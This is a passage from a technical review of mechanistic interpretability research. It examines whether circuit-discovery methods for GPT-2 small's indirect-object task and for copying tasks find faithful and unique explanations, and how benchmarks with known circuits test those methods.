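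Franco and colleagues grouped the traces by how many signals they shared. The traces from GPT-2 small formed two distinct groups, one for sentences that name the recipient first (called ABBA, as in "Mary and John … John") and one for sentences that name the giver first (called BABA, as in "John and Mary … John"). Within each group, the wording made no clear difference. But the traces from Pythia-160M formed smaller groups that corresponded to the wording.

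Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receives very different signals in each. In an example with the giver first, four heads mark the recipient as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses this to find the name. When the recipient comes first, that cue can't work, and the signals seem to reflect more general features of parallel phrases. Another language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Their traces cover only prompts that the model answered correctly, and don't follow information back through the MLP layers.

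Different traces don't necessarily mean that one group's circuit would fail on the other group's sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this directly by finding a circuit on one variant of a task and running it on another. Let $f_{ij}$ be the faithfulness, with the ablated baseline subtracted, of the circuit found on variant $i$ when it runs on variant $j$. The shortfall is

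$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f_{jj} - f_{ij}$$

This test compares the circuit found on the original prompts with one found on the variant, using the same test sentences for both, so the original circuit isn't penalized when a variant is hard for every circuit. The original circuit fails to transfer only if it falls short of the variant's circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. For IOI in GPT-2 small, that variation was 3 to 10 percentage points.

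All the circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, which the researchers chose with EAP-IG. These are some of the faithfulness scores for GPT-2 small, where "letters" means that the sentences refer to "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of using names:

| Circuit found on | Tested on recipient first | Tested on giver first | Tested on both orders | Tested on letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | 59% | 52% | 53% | 43% |
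| Giver first | 55% | 85% | 85% | 77% |
| Both orders | 40% | 76% | 73% | 56% |
| Letters | 46% | 62% | 60% | 83% |

The recipient-first circuit falls 33 points short on giver-first sentences, but the giver-first circuit falls only 4 points short on recipient-first sentences. When the researchers chose edges by ablating them directly instead of using gradients, the transfer again failed in just one direction. The model therefore probably uses overlapping mechanisms for the two name orders. The recipient-first circuit may also simply be poor, since it recovers only 59% on recipient-first sentences.

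The names and letters variants are a clearer case. Each variant's circuit falls short on the other's sentences, by 27 and 13 points. Of GPT-2 small's seven pairs of IOI variants, only this one failed in both directions. The other six transferred in one direction.

The circuit found on both orders together scores 40% on recipient-first sentences, lower than either circuit found on a single order. An average over both orders hides this low score. In a more extreme example, the same researchers searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of IOI and a task of continuing repeated sequences. GPT-2 small's separate circuits for these tasks scored only 24% and −47% on each other's prompts. The circuit from the mixture scored 63% on both, and 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A good score on a varied dataset is therefore poor evidence that the model handles all of it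 in the same way.

### Sentences that the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small rarely prefers the wrong name, but an explanation of how it chooses should also cover the times when it does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 IOI sentences and found 884 such errors. They then checked whether circuits chose the same name as the model, and kept separate scores for the sentences that the model got right and wrong:

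$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{same choice} \mid \text{model right}), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{same choice} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all the sentences without reproducing any of the model's errors, so a single agreement score over all the sentences would be almost useless for testing whether the circuit reproduces those errors.

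The researchers tested the published circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods: ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

| Circuit | Size | Agreement when model is right, mean ablation | Agreement when model is wrong, mean ablation | Model right, resampling | Model wrong, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
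| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, every circuit reproduces fewer than half, because it usually picks the right name even where the model doesn't. The published circuit reproduces only 15% of the errors, although it recovers 96% of the average logit difference in the same test. EAP-IG's circuit reproduces the most, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges.

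Resampling increases the agreement on errors, but for most of the circuits it also lowers agreement on correct answers by several points. A circuit that receives misleading values makes more mistakes, and some of them match the model's by chance. The published circuit does no better under optimal ablation, the most lenient method, where it reproduces only 10% of the errors.

All three automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, whether or not the model was correct. But the model was wrong on only 135 of the 13,000 sentences in the search data, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the ACDC search with half of the total weight on errors. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the lower agreement on errors in other tasks either.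 When Gemma-2 2B answered multiple-choice science questions, 38% of the search data were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

A more serious objection is that when the model errs, it tends to prefer the wrong name only slightly, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers for which the gap between the two names' logits was the same size to within 0.1. Under mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. For EAP-IG, the figures were 81.9% and 42.4%. Small logit gaps therefore explain some of the difference in agreement for EAP-IG but very little for the published circuit.

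The same control made a large difference on some other tasks. For a small circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% for errors. The evidence that the published IOI circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors is therefore firm, but the finding does not hold for all circuits.

### Restoring the missing errors

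If the published circuit omits the parts that cause the errors, adding them should reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues considered 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, tested those exactly, and kept the ones that reproduced more errors without losing much agreement on correct answers. The final extension had 63 additions, compared with 26 heads in the original circuit.

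They tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong:

| Circuit, under mean ablation | Agreement when model is right | Agreement when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| Published circuit with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| Published circuit with the 63 chosen additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

The extension reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers, a drop of 0.41 percentage points. On another sample of 5,200 sentences, the drop was 0.85 points, above the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

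The constant-bias row tests whether the extension reproduces the model's errors simply by raising the repeated name's logit on every sentence, which would make any circuit produce more errors. When the bias was set so that the circuit lost as many correct answers as it did with the extension, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so the extension must distinguish the sentences the model gets wrong from the others. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. Adding almost any heads therefore gives some of the improvement, but most of it depends on which heads are added.

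The additions also helped under resampling, although the search had used only mean ablation. Agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be just an artifact of mean ablation.

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions led the circuit to reproduce 137 more of the model's errors. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model completes with "Courtney". The restored heads change the signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then attend more to the giver. When the researchers put only this changed signal into the published circuit, it reproduced 120 of the 137 errors, so the heads already in the circuit can produce the wrong name when they receive that signal.

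The object contributes to that input. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object's position with the information for "snack", leaving the sentence unchanged. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of the corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads. This is the best available evidence for how a word that plays no part in the published algorithm can affect the answer, though it doesn't show which property of a bone matters.

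In a separate route to the errors, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the recipient's name, "Sara", so that the name movers attend to it less and the negative name movers attend to it more. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Neither route explains the errors that the extension still misses.

### What a circuit for one set of sentences explains

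A defender of the published circuit could reply that Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm sufficient for the task and measured averages over sentences from their 15 templates. Their claim doesn't cover letters in place of names or stories that mention Mary three times. On this view, Nainani and colleagues found the limits of the circuit's range but didn't refute it within that range.

This defence works well against the tests on new kinds of sentence, but less well against the others. The original templates include both name orders, and Zhang and colleagues collected the model's errors from the same 15 families of templates. Those errors make up less than 1% of the sentences and barely affect an average, so the original faithfulness score is still valid, but it is a less demanding measure than agreement on each sentence.

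Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the negative name movers, which are heads that work against the right answer, and their completeness criterion requires the circuit to contain every part that the model uses for the task. This makes it hard to justify leaving out heads that sometimes cause the model to pick the wrong name. A defender could argue that a circuit needs to contain only what helps with the task, and that whatever causes errors is interference. That position is reasonable for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small is able to pick the right name, but it doesn't fit the published circuit very well.

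Only the claim about the circuit's average behavior still holds, and only for ordinary two-name sentences. The model may use other heads to settle individual cases. This limits the circuit's use for explaining errors. When GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name, the circuit under mean ablation chooses the right one about 85% of the time.

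## Finding rival circuits for the same task

GPT-2 small may use different circuits for different kinds of IOI sentence. Several circuits could also pass the same tests on the same sentences, in which case even an excellent score wouldn't show which one the model uses. In a network small enough to try every possible circuit, researchers can find every one that passes.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

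Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that can meet the criteria. The researchers trained small MLPs on logic gates, including one on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. That network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it had only 18 connections.

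They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then interpreted each of the 85 by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. An interpretation was valid if the neuron's activations split cleanly into values standing for 0 and values standing for 1, as the gate required. Several interpretations can be valid because there is more than one way to compute XOR:

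$$a \oplus b = (a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) = (a \land \lnot b) \lor (\lnot a \land b)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The first formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The second checks separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. Each perfect circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

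The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score on this causal test couldn't show which algorithm the network used.

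The 85 circuits are less varied than their number suggests. They are built from only 18 connections, so they must overlap heavily, and adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. A minimality test would remove the circuits with idle connections, but researchers couldn't use it to choose between the two algorithms.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so a language model that uses the same parts for many tasks may have fewer rival circuits. But they also found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes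 handwritten zeros from ones.

### Pushing a search away from its first answer

Nobody can try every circuit in GPT-2 small, whose 32,491 edges have about $10^{9{,}780}$ subsets. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched for one circuit and then for another that avoided it. They gave each edge $e$ a trainable number $l_e$, and the higher this number, the more likely the search was to keep the edge. The other edges carried zeros. Gradient descent adjusted the numbers to minimise

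$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + w_1 L_{\text{size}} + w_2 L_{\text{rest}} + w_3 P$$

where each $w$ sets the weight of a term. The first term rewards a subgraph for giving the model's answers, and the second rewards it for being small. The third, the completeness term, rewards it if the rest of the model fails at the task without it. The last is the overlap penalty,

$$P = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

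where $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ contains the edges that an earlier search selected, and $\sigma$ converts $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1. Reusing an edge from $R$ adds to the penalty, so the search does it only if the edge improves the other terms enough. For IOI, this produced two subgraphs:

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
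| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found subgraphs that overlapped by 18.5%. The two subgraphs share 64% of their nodes, so they differ mostly in how they connect the model's components.

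An accuracy of 100% means only that the subgraph gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on sentences the full model already gets right. The subgraph's logit difference could still be far from the model's.

The researchers then ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. But 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and they would cover about 14,300 edges between them, whereas the 20 subgraphs covered 7,382. The 11 shared edges also score over 90% by themselves, so they look a lot like a common core, with the other edges varying from run to run.

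### The three-edge subgraph

Chen and colleagues tried every smaller combination of those 11 edges and found a set of three that scores 86.7% by itself. These three edges form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the logits.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to, normally "Mary". In the three-edge subgraph, nothing reaches its queries or keys, so it has to attend equally to every position in the text. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower John's logit about twice as much as Mary's, which would leave Mary with the higher logit. This explanation is an inference from the subgraph's edges, but if it is right, the subgraph solves the task differently from the intact model.

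No single edge of the three is indispensable. These are the full model's accuracies after removing some of them:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The large effect of the second removal is hard to explain. The edges form a single chain, so removing one already breaks it, and the large drop must involve other routes through the model. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model still distinguishes the two names but usually ranks the wrong one higher.

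The three edges do seem to be needed as a group. When the researchers barred the search from using any of them, it found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80% on a set of sentences that included both name orders. When they ran the search separately for each order, it did find good subgraphs, and they take this as evidence that even the group isn't needed. But if every sentence names the recipient first, a subgraph can succeed by always choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. Finding rival circuits for that easier task doesn't show that IOI has them.

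### Whether the intact model uses either subgraph

Chen and colleagues argue that the rival subgraphs are all active in the undamaged model, unlike backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The effect of removing subgraph A is hard to reconcile with this. Accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of subgraph B's 1,289 edges remain, along with everything else outside A. If B were an independent mechanism, the model should still be able to do the task, as in the imaginary model with two identical sub-circuits that Wang and colleagues used to explain completeness.

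The 96 shared edges may be responsible. A and B probably both use the three-edge chain, since searches without it did badly. Removing that chain alone brings the model down to 31%. If the shared edges are responsible, we can learn very little from the result about the thousand or so other edges in each subgraph.

The search also optimises for accuracy near 50% when the subgraph is removed. Its completeness term comes from DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. The term pushes the answers from the rest of the model towards an even split between the options. A result near 50% is therefore partly a product of the optimisation and shouldn't count as independent evidence that the model relies on the subgraph.

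Removing so many edges might even damage the model in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLP layers harmed unrelated tasks about as much as ablating those tasks' own circuits did. That study ablated whole components, so its result may not apply to edges. Measuring A's effect on other tasks would show whether the damage is general.

The experiments show that each subgraph is sufficient for the task when everything else is set to zero, but not that GPT-2 small uses either one. A better test would keep the edges that A and B share intact. If A and B are independent mechanisms, the model should still perform the task when it loses only the edges unique to A or only those unique to B, but fail when it loses both sets.

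### Whether the search finds a circuit or builds one

A search that optimises which edges to keep might construct a solution that the model never had. Research on untrained networks makes this a serious possibility. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), researchers took an image classifier with random weights and, without changing any of them, found a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller trained classifier. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), such results suggest that pruning a random network with a good enough method works as well as training one. The random network had no learned mechanism to find, so the selection must have created the ability.

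A search over masks has less freedom in GPT-2 small than in the image classifiers, because it selects from 32,491 connections between trained components rather than millions of individual weights. But picking one of two names is far easier than classifying photographs, and the behaviour of head 10.7 suggests how removing connections could give a trained component a new function.

The obvious control is to run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used a similar control to test sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. It found that sparse autoencoders can produce apparently meaningful features even in a random transformer.

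Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation as the strictest test, because mean and resampled activations can retain traces of the original input. They report that earlier circuits perform close to chance when everything outside them is set to zero, and they attribute this to the circuits rather than the ablation. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that outside components contribute to a circuit's performance, but it doesn't address whether the zeros change what the components inside the circuit do.

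Chen and colleagues partly answer this by repeating their searches with other methods, two of which don't use zeros. Their runs varied only in arbitrary ways, such as the order in which ACDC considered the heads of a layer:

| Search and goal | Replacement | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with penalty, right name | Zeros | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
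| DiscoGP without penalty, right name | Zeros | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| ACDC, full output | Zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| ACDC, full output | Resampled values | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Edge Pruning, right name | Resampled values | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, full output | Resampled values | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |

The circuits still vary when the search doesn't use zero ablation, so zero ablation can't be the only cause. But they vary much less if the search also has to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Nearly half of the average circuit then recurs in every run, compared with about a tenth when Edge Pruning only has to get the name right. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the full output forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. It could equally be that many unrelated solutions can choose correctly between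 two names. None of these comparisons uses random weights, so they don't resolve the main objection.

They also offer a mathematical argument that rivals are inevitable. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to each logit, and that the effect of a subgraph is the sum over its edges. If a subgraph has $s$ edges, no edge changes a logit by more than $B$, and researchers measure $D$ logits across all their prompts, then rounding each effect to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ leaves at most

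$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

distinguishable results. If there are more than $K$ subgraphs, at least two must give the same rounded result.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. There are about $10^{1{,}937}$ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges. Even with rounding as coarse as the largest effect of a single edge, $K$ exceeds that number once $D$ reaches about 590, or roughly 300 sentences with two names each. A larger test set could therefore rule out the coincidence. The theorem also assumes that the two subgraphs agree with the full model, whereas the argument shows only that they agree with each other.

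### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a task that suits induction heads. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. Copying works the same way whatever the words are, so they had no reason to expect a separate mechanism for each band.

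They ran ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, three times per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Overlap is again the Jaccard index:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
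| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the 1.4B model, two circuits typically share well under half of their edges, yet each works almost as well on other words as on the words it was found on. Two searches on the same band find circuits that differ almost as much as those from searches on different bands, so most of the variation isn't due to the kind of word.

The share of edges that appear under all five conditions falls from 74% in the 70M model to 27% in the 1.4B model, where these edges recover 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But the edges that appear under at least three conditions together recover at least 99% of circuit performance in all four models above 70M. In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all five conditions still involve all 25 heads that attend in the way induction heads should. The searches therefore find the same copying heads and differ in less important connections.

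Circuits transfer better from rare words to common ones than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Even so, the smaller circuits lack something that helps with rare words.

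The researchers also measured the gain from edges outside the all-condition core, and report that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81–97% as much as they help their own. However, the reported gains equal the whole gap between that core and the complete circuits, so they probably include the effect of edges that several bands share. The transfer of complete circuits is clearer evidence.

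They then swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time in both cases. The swap worked best in late layers, where the answer is largely determined, so the result is good evidence that models represent the answer the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that they compute it the same way.

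### Checking that the tests can detect two mechanisms

Finding no functional difference is weak evidence unless the tests can detect one, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer disrupted copying but not recall, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers thus knew, before searching for circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules. They then applied the same procedure as before:

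| Comparison | Overlap | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.789 | 99.9% of the original |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | 57.7% |

The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, which makes the result for copying more convincing. This control doesn't cover two ways of copying that both rely on attention heads, which would be harder to tell apart. ACDC also kept or dropped each edge at all positions at once, so the tests could miss circuits that use the same edges at different positions.

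A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. In every model, the edges common to at least three conditions recovered an average of 99.6% or more of the circuits' accuracy.

### How keeping extra edges inflates accuracy

Many studies test a circuit by keeping the whole output of every component in it, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls source-level evaluation. Even if a search selected only one edge from a head to a later component, the head's output still reaches every later component during the test.

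The researchers tested the edges common to all five conditions both ways. In the 1.4B model, accuracy was about 12% when they kept only those edges and about 97% when they kept all the outgoing edges of the same components. The increase was 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the 70M model. Keeping all the outgoing edges can thus make an incomplete set look almost perfect. It can also make two very different sets look equally good, because it adds back most of the edges on which they differ.

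The 85 points apply to this small core. The complete circuits score around 90% in the larger models when the test keeps only their selected edges, so keeping extra edges could inflate their scores far less. Extra edges also don't always raise the score. The published IOI circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues kept only its proposed edges.

### Many mechanisms or many descriptions

The IOI and copying studies share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and both conclude that a single search doesn't reveal a unique circuit for a task. But Chen and colleagues treat each subgraph as a separate mechanism, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the subgraphs as different descriptions of one computation.

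Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network, so by their standard even interchangeable copying circuits could be rivals. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) point out that the field has no shared formal way to decide when two findings support the same mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose conditions for deciding this based on how similar the models' internal representations are.

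The evidence is also stronger for the copying study's conclusion than for the IOI study's. The copying study tested whether circuits transfer, identified a core that does nearly all of the copying, and showed that its methods can detect separate mechanisms. The IOI study mainly compared edges and accuracy, but it also found a small core that appears in all 20 subgraphs and performs most of the task. "One mechanism with many descriptions" is therefore well supported for copying and plausible for IOI on a fixed set of sentences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* doesn't claim to have ruled out several independent pathways. Doing so would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

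GPT-2 small could still use different mechanisms for different kinds of IOI sentence. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, some pairs of IOI variants failed the transfer test in both directions in all three models. This is much better evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap between two subgraphs that both score 100% on the same sentences.

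## Checking the tests where the answer is known

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, so when two searches return different circuits, researchers have no known answer to compare them with. They can instead try the searches on a model they built themselves, where they know the circuit. They can also run a test on a model that has learned nothing and see whether the test still finds a mechanism.

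### Compiled transformers

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer without any training. The program determines what each component does. The two compiled circuits that passed Shi and colleagues' strict tests came from Tracr models.

Even in these models, the true circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with X-Proportion, a compiled model that outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are x. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. One edge runs directly from the input embeddings to the only attention head the model uses, and the head uses this edge only to get each token's position.

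Resampling this edge from another sequence changes nothing, because the edge carries the same positions in every sequence. Setting it to zero removes those positions from the head's input, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs to the true circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion and a second compiled model to compare three search methods, including their own ACDC. The methods relied on resampling, or on approximations to it, but the list of correct edges came from zero ablation, so all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of whole components, then compared the results of all three with a list based on resampling. All three recovered the circuit perfectly in both models, so the apparent mistakes had come from using the zero-ablation list.

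### Realistic weights around a known circuit

Most of the weights and activations in compiled models are zero, so a search method that works on them might fail on a network trained by gradient descent. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a chosen circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified IOI circuit.

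Their training method starts by assigning each step of the chosen algorithm to a component of the network. It then combines three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{inside}} + w\,L_{\text{outside}}$$

The first penalises wrong answers. For the second, the trainer replaces the value of one step in the algorithm with its value on another input, and makes the matching replacement in the network component assigned to that step. It penalises any difference between the algorithm's output and the network's. The third penalises the network if its answer changes when the trainer replaces a component that has no assigned step. The weight $w$ was between 0.4 and 10 for the main models.

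In an earlier version of the method, which lacked the third penalty, the assigned components behaved as intended, but other components still influenced the answer, so the chosen circuit wasn't the whole circuit. With the third penalty, Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both kinds of replacement had the intended result on every validation example.

The IOI model has six layers with four heads each. One step outputs the first position of a repeated token, the next copies the token from the previous position and passes it on, and the last raises the logits of all names except the inhibited ones. This is recognisably the algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed, but without backup or negative name movers.

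The finished weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC at various thresholds, ablated what it left out of the circuit, and measured accuracy. The results resembled those from ordinarily trained models more closely than the results from compiled models did.

When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with averages, only those in the circuit mattered, as intended. When they used zeros, some components outside the circuit mattered too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The X-Proportion example suggests a third explanation, that zero ablation removes a constant the network needs. Components outside the circuit can still supply such a constant because the training penalises them only for passing on information that varies between inputs.

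On 16 of the models, ACDC found the true edges significantly better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons against circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between the two. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a non-significant difference over 16 models is not enough evidence to establish that.

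The way Gupta and colleagues built the models may also have affected the ranking. They trained the models to perfect scores, which left very small gradients, and they suggest this is one reason subnetwork probing and the simplest gradient method did badly. Those methods might do better on a language model.

### A benchmark without an answer key

For trained language models, Mueller and colleagues had to fall back on faithfulness. Their benchmark asks each method to rank a model's edges, builds circuits from the top-ranked ones at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and computes the faithfulness $f$ of each. The two summary measures are

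$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. These are the two averages over circuit sizes from the first section, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD). The benchmark joins the ten measured points with straight lines to approximate the areas.

They also trained their own version of the *InterpBench* IOI model, so that they could check rankings against known edges. The measure there is AUROC, the chance that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, with 0.5 expected from guessing. These are some of the IOI results:

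| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CPR, GPT-2 small (higher is better) | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each edge in turn | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Single gradient, resampled values | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Single gradient, mean values | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
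| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The random ranking's CPR of 0.25 and CMD of 0.75 in the table can be explained by circuits that recover nothing until they have more than half of the edges. The straight line from 0 at 50% of the edges to 1 at 100% gives exactly those scores.

CMD is a fair summary of a whole ranking, but it gives little weight to the small circuits that researchers most want to explain. Six of the ten sizes contain 5% of the edges or fewer, and together they cover only a twentieth of the area. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 2% of GPT-2 small's edges, about 650, and everything with 5% or more, its CMD would still be about 0.03, similar to that of most methods in the table.

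Ablating each edge in turn gives the best CMD on GPT-2 small and the worst AUROC, 0.28, on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and point out that removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. But too few examples should push the AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.28 means that true edges tended to rank below false ones. Random rankings averaged 0.44 over three runs, so chance may explain part of the shortfall from 0.5.

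The single-gradient method with mean values shows the reverse pattern, with a poor CMD and the second-best AUROC in the table. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit with resampled values. This favours methods that also use resampled values in their search, much as the wrong answer key lowered the searches' scores on X-Proportion. The CMD and AUROC columns come from different models, so comparing them doesn't prove that faithful circuits are wrong. But a method's faithfulness on GPT-2 small was clearly a poor guide to whether it would find the right edges in the model where those edges are known.

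Later work on the benchmark has mostly improved the search methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, entries did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* added RelP, which computes gradients after replacing the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, RelP and three older methods all had a CMD of 0.01, so IOI no longer separates the best methods on that model.

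### Finding an algorithm in a random network

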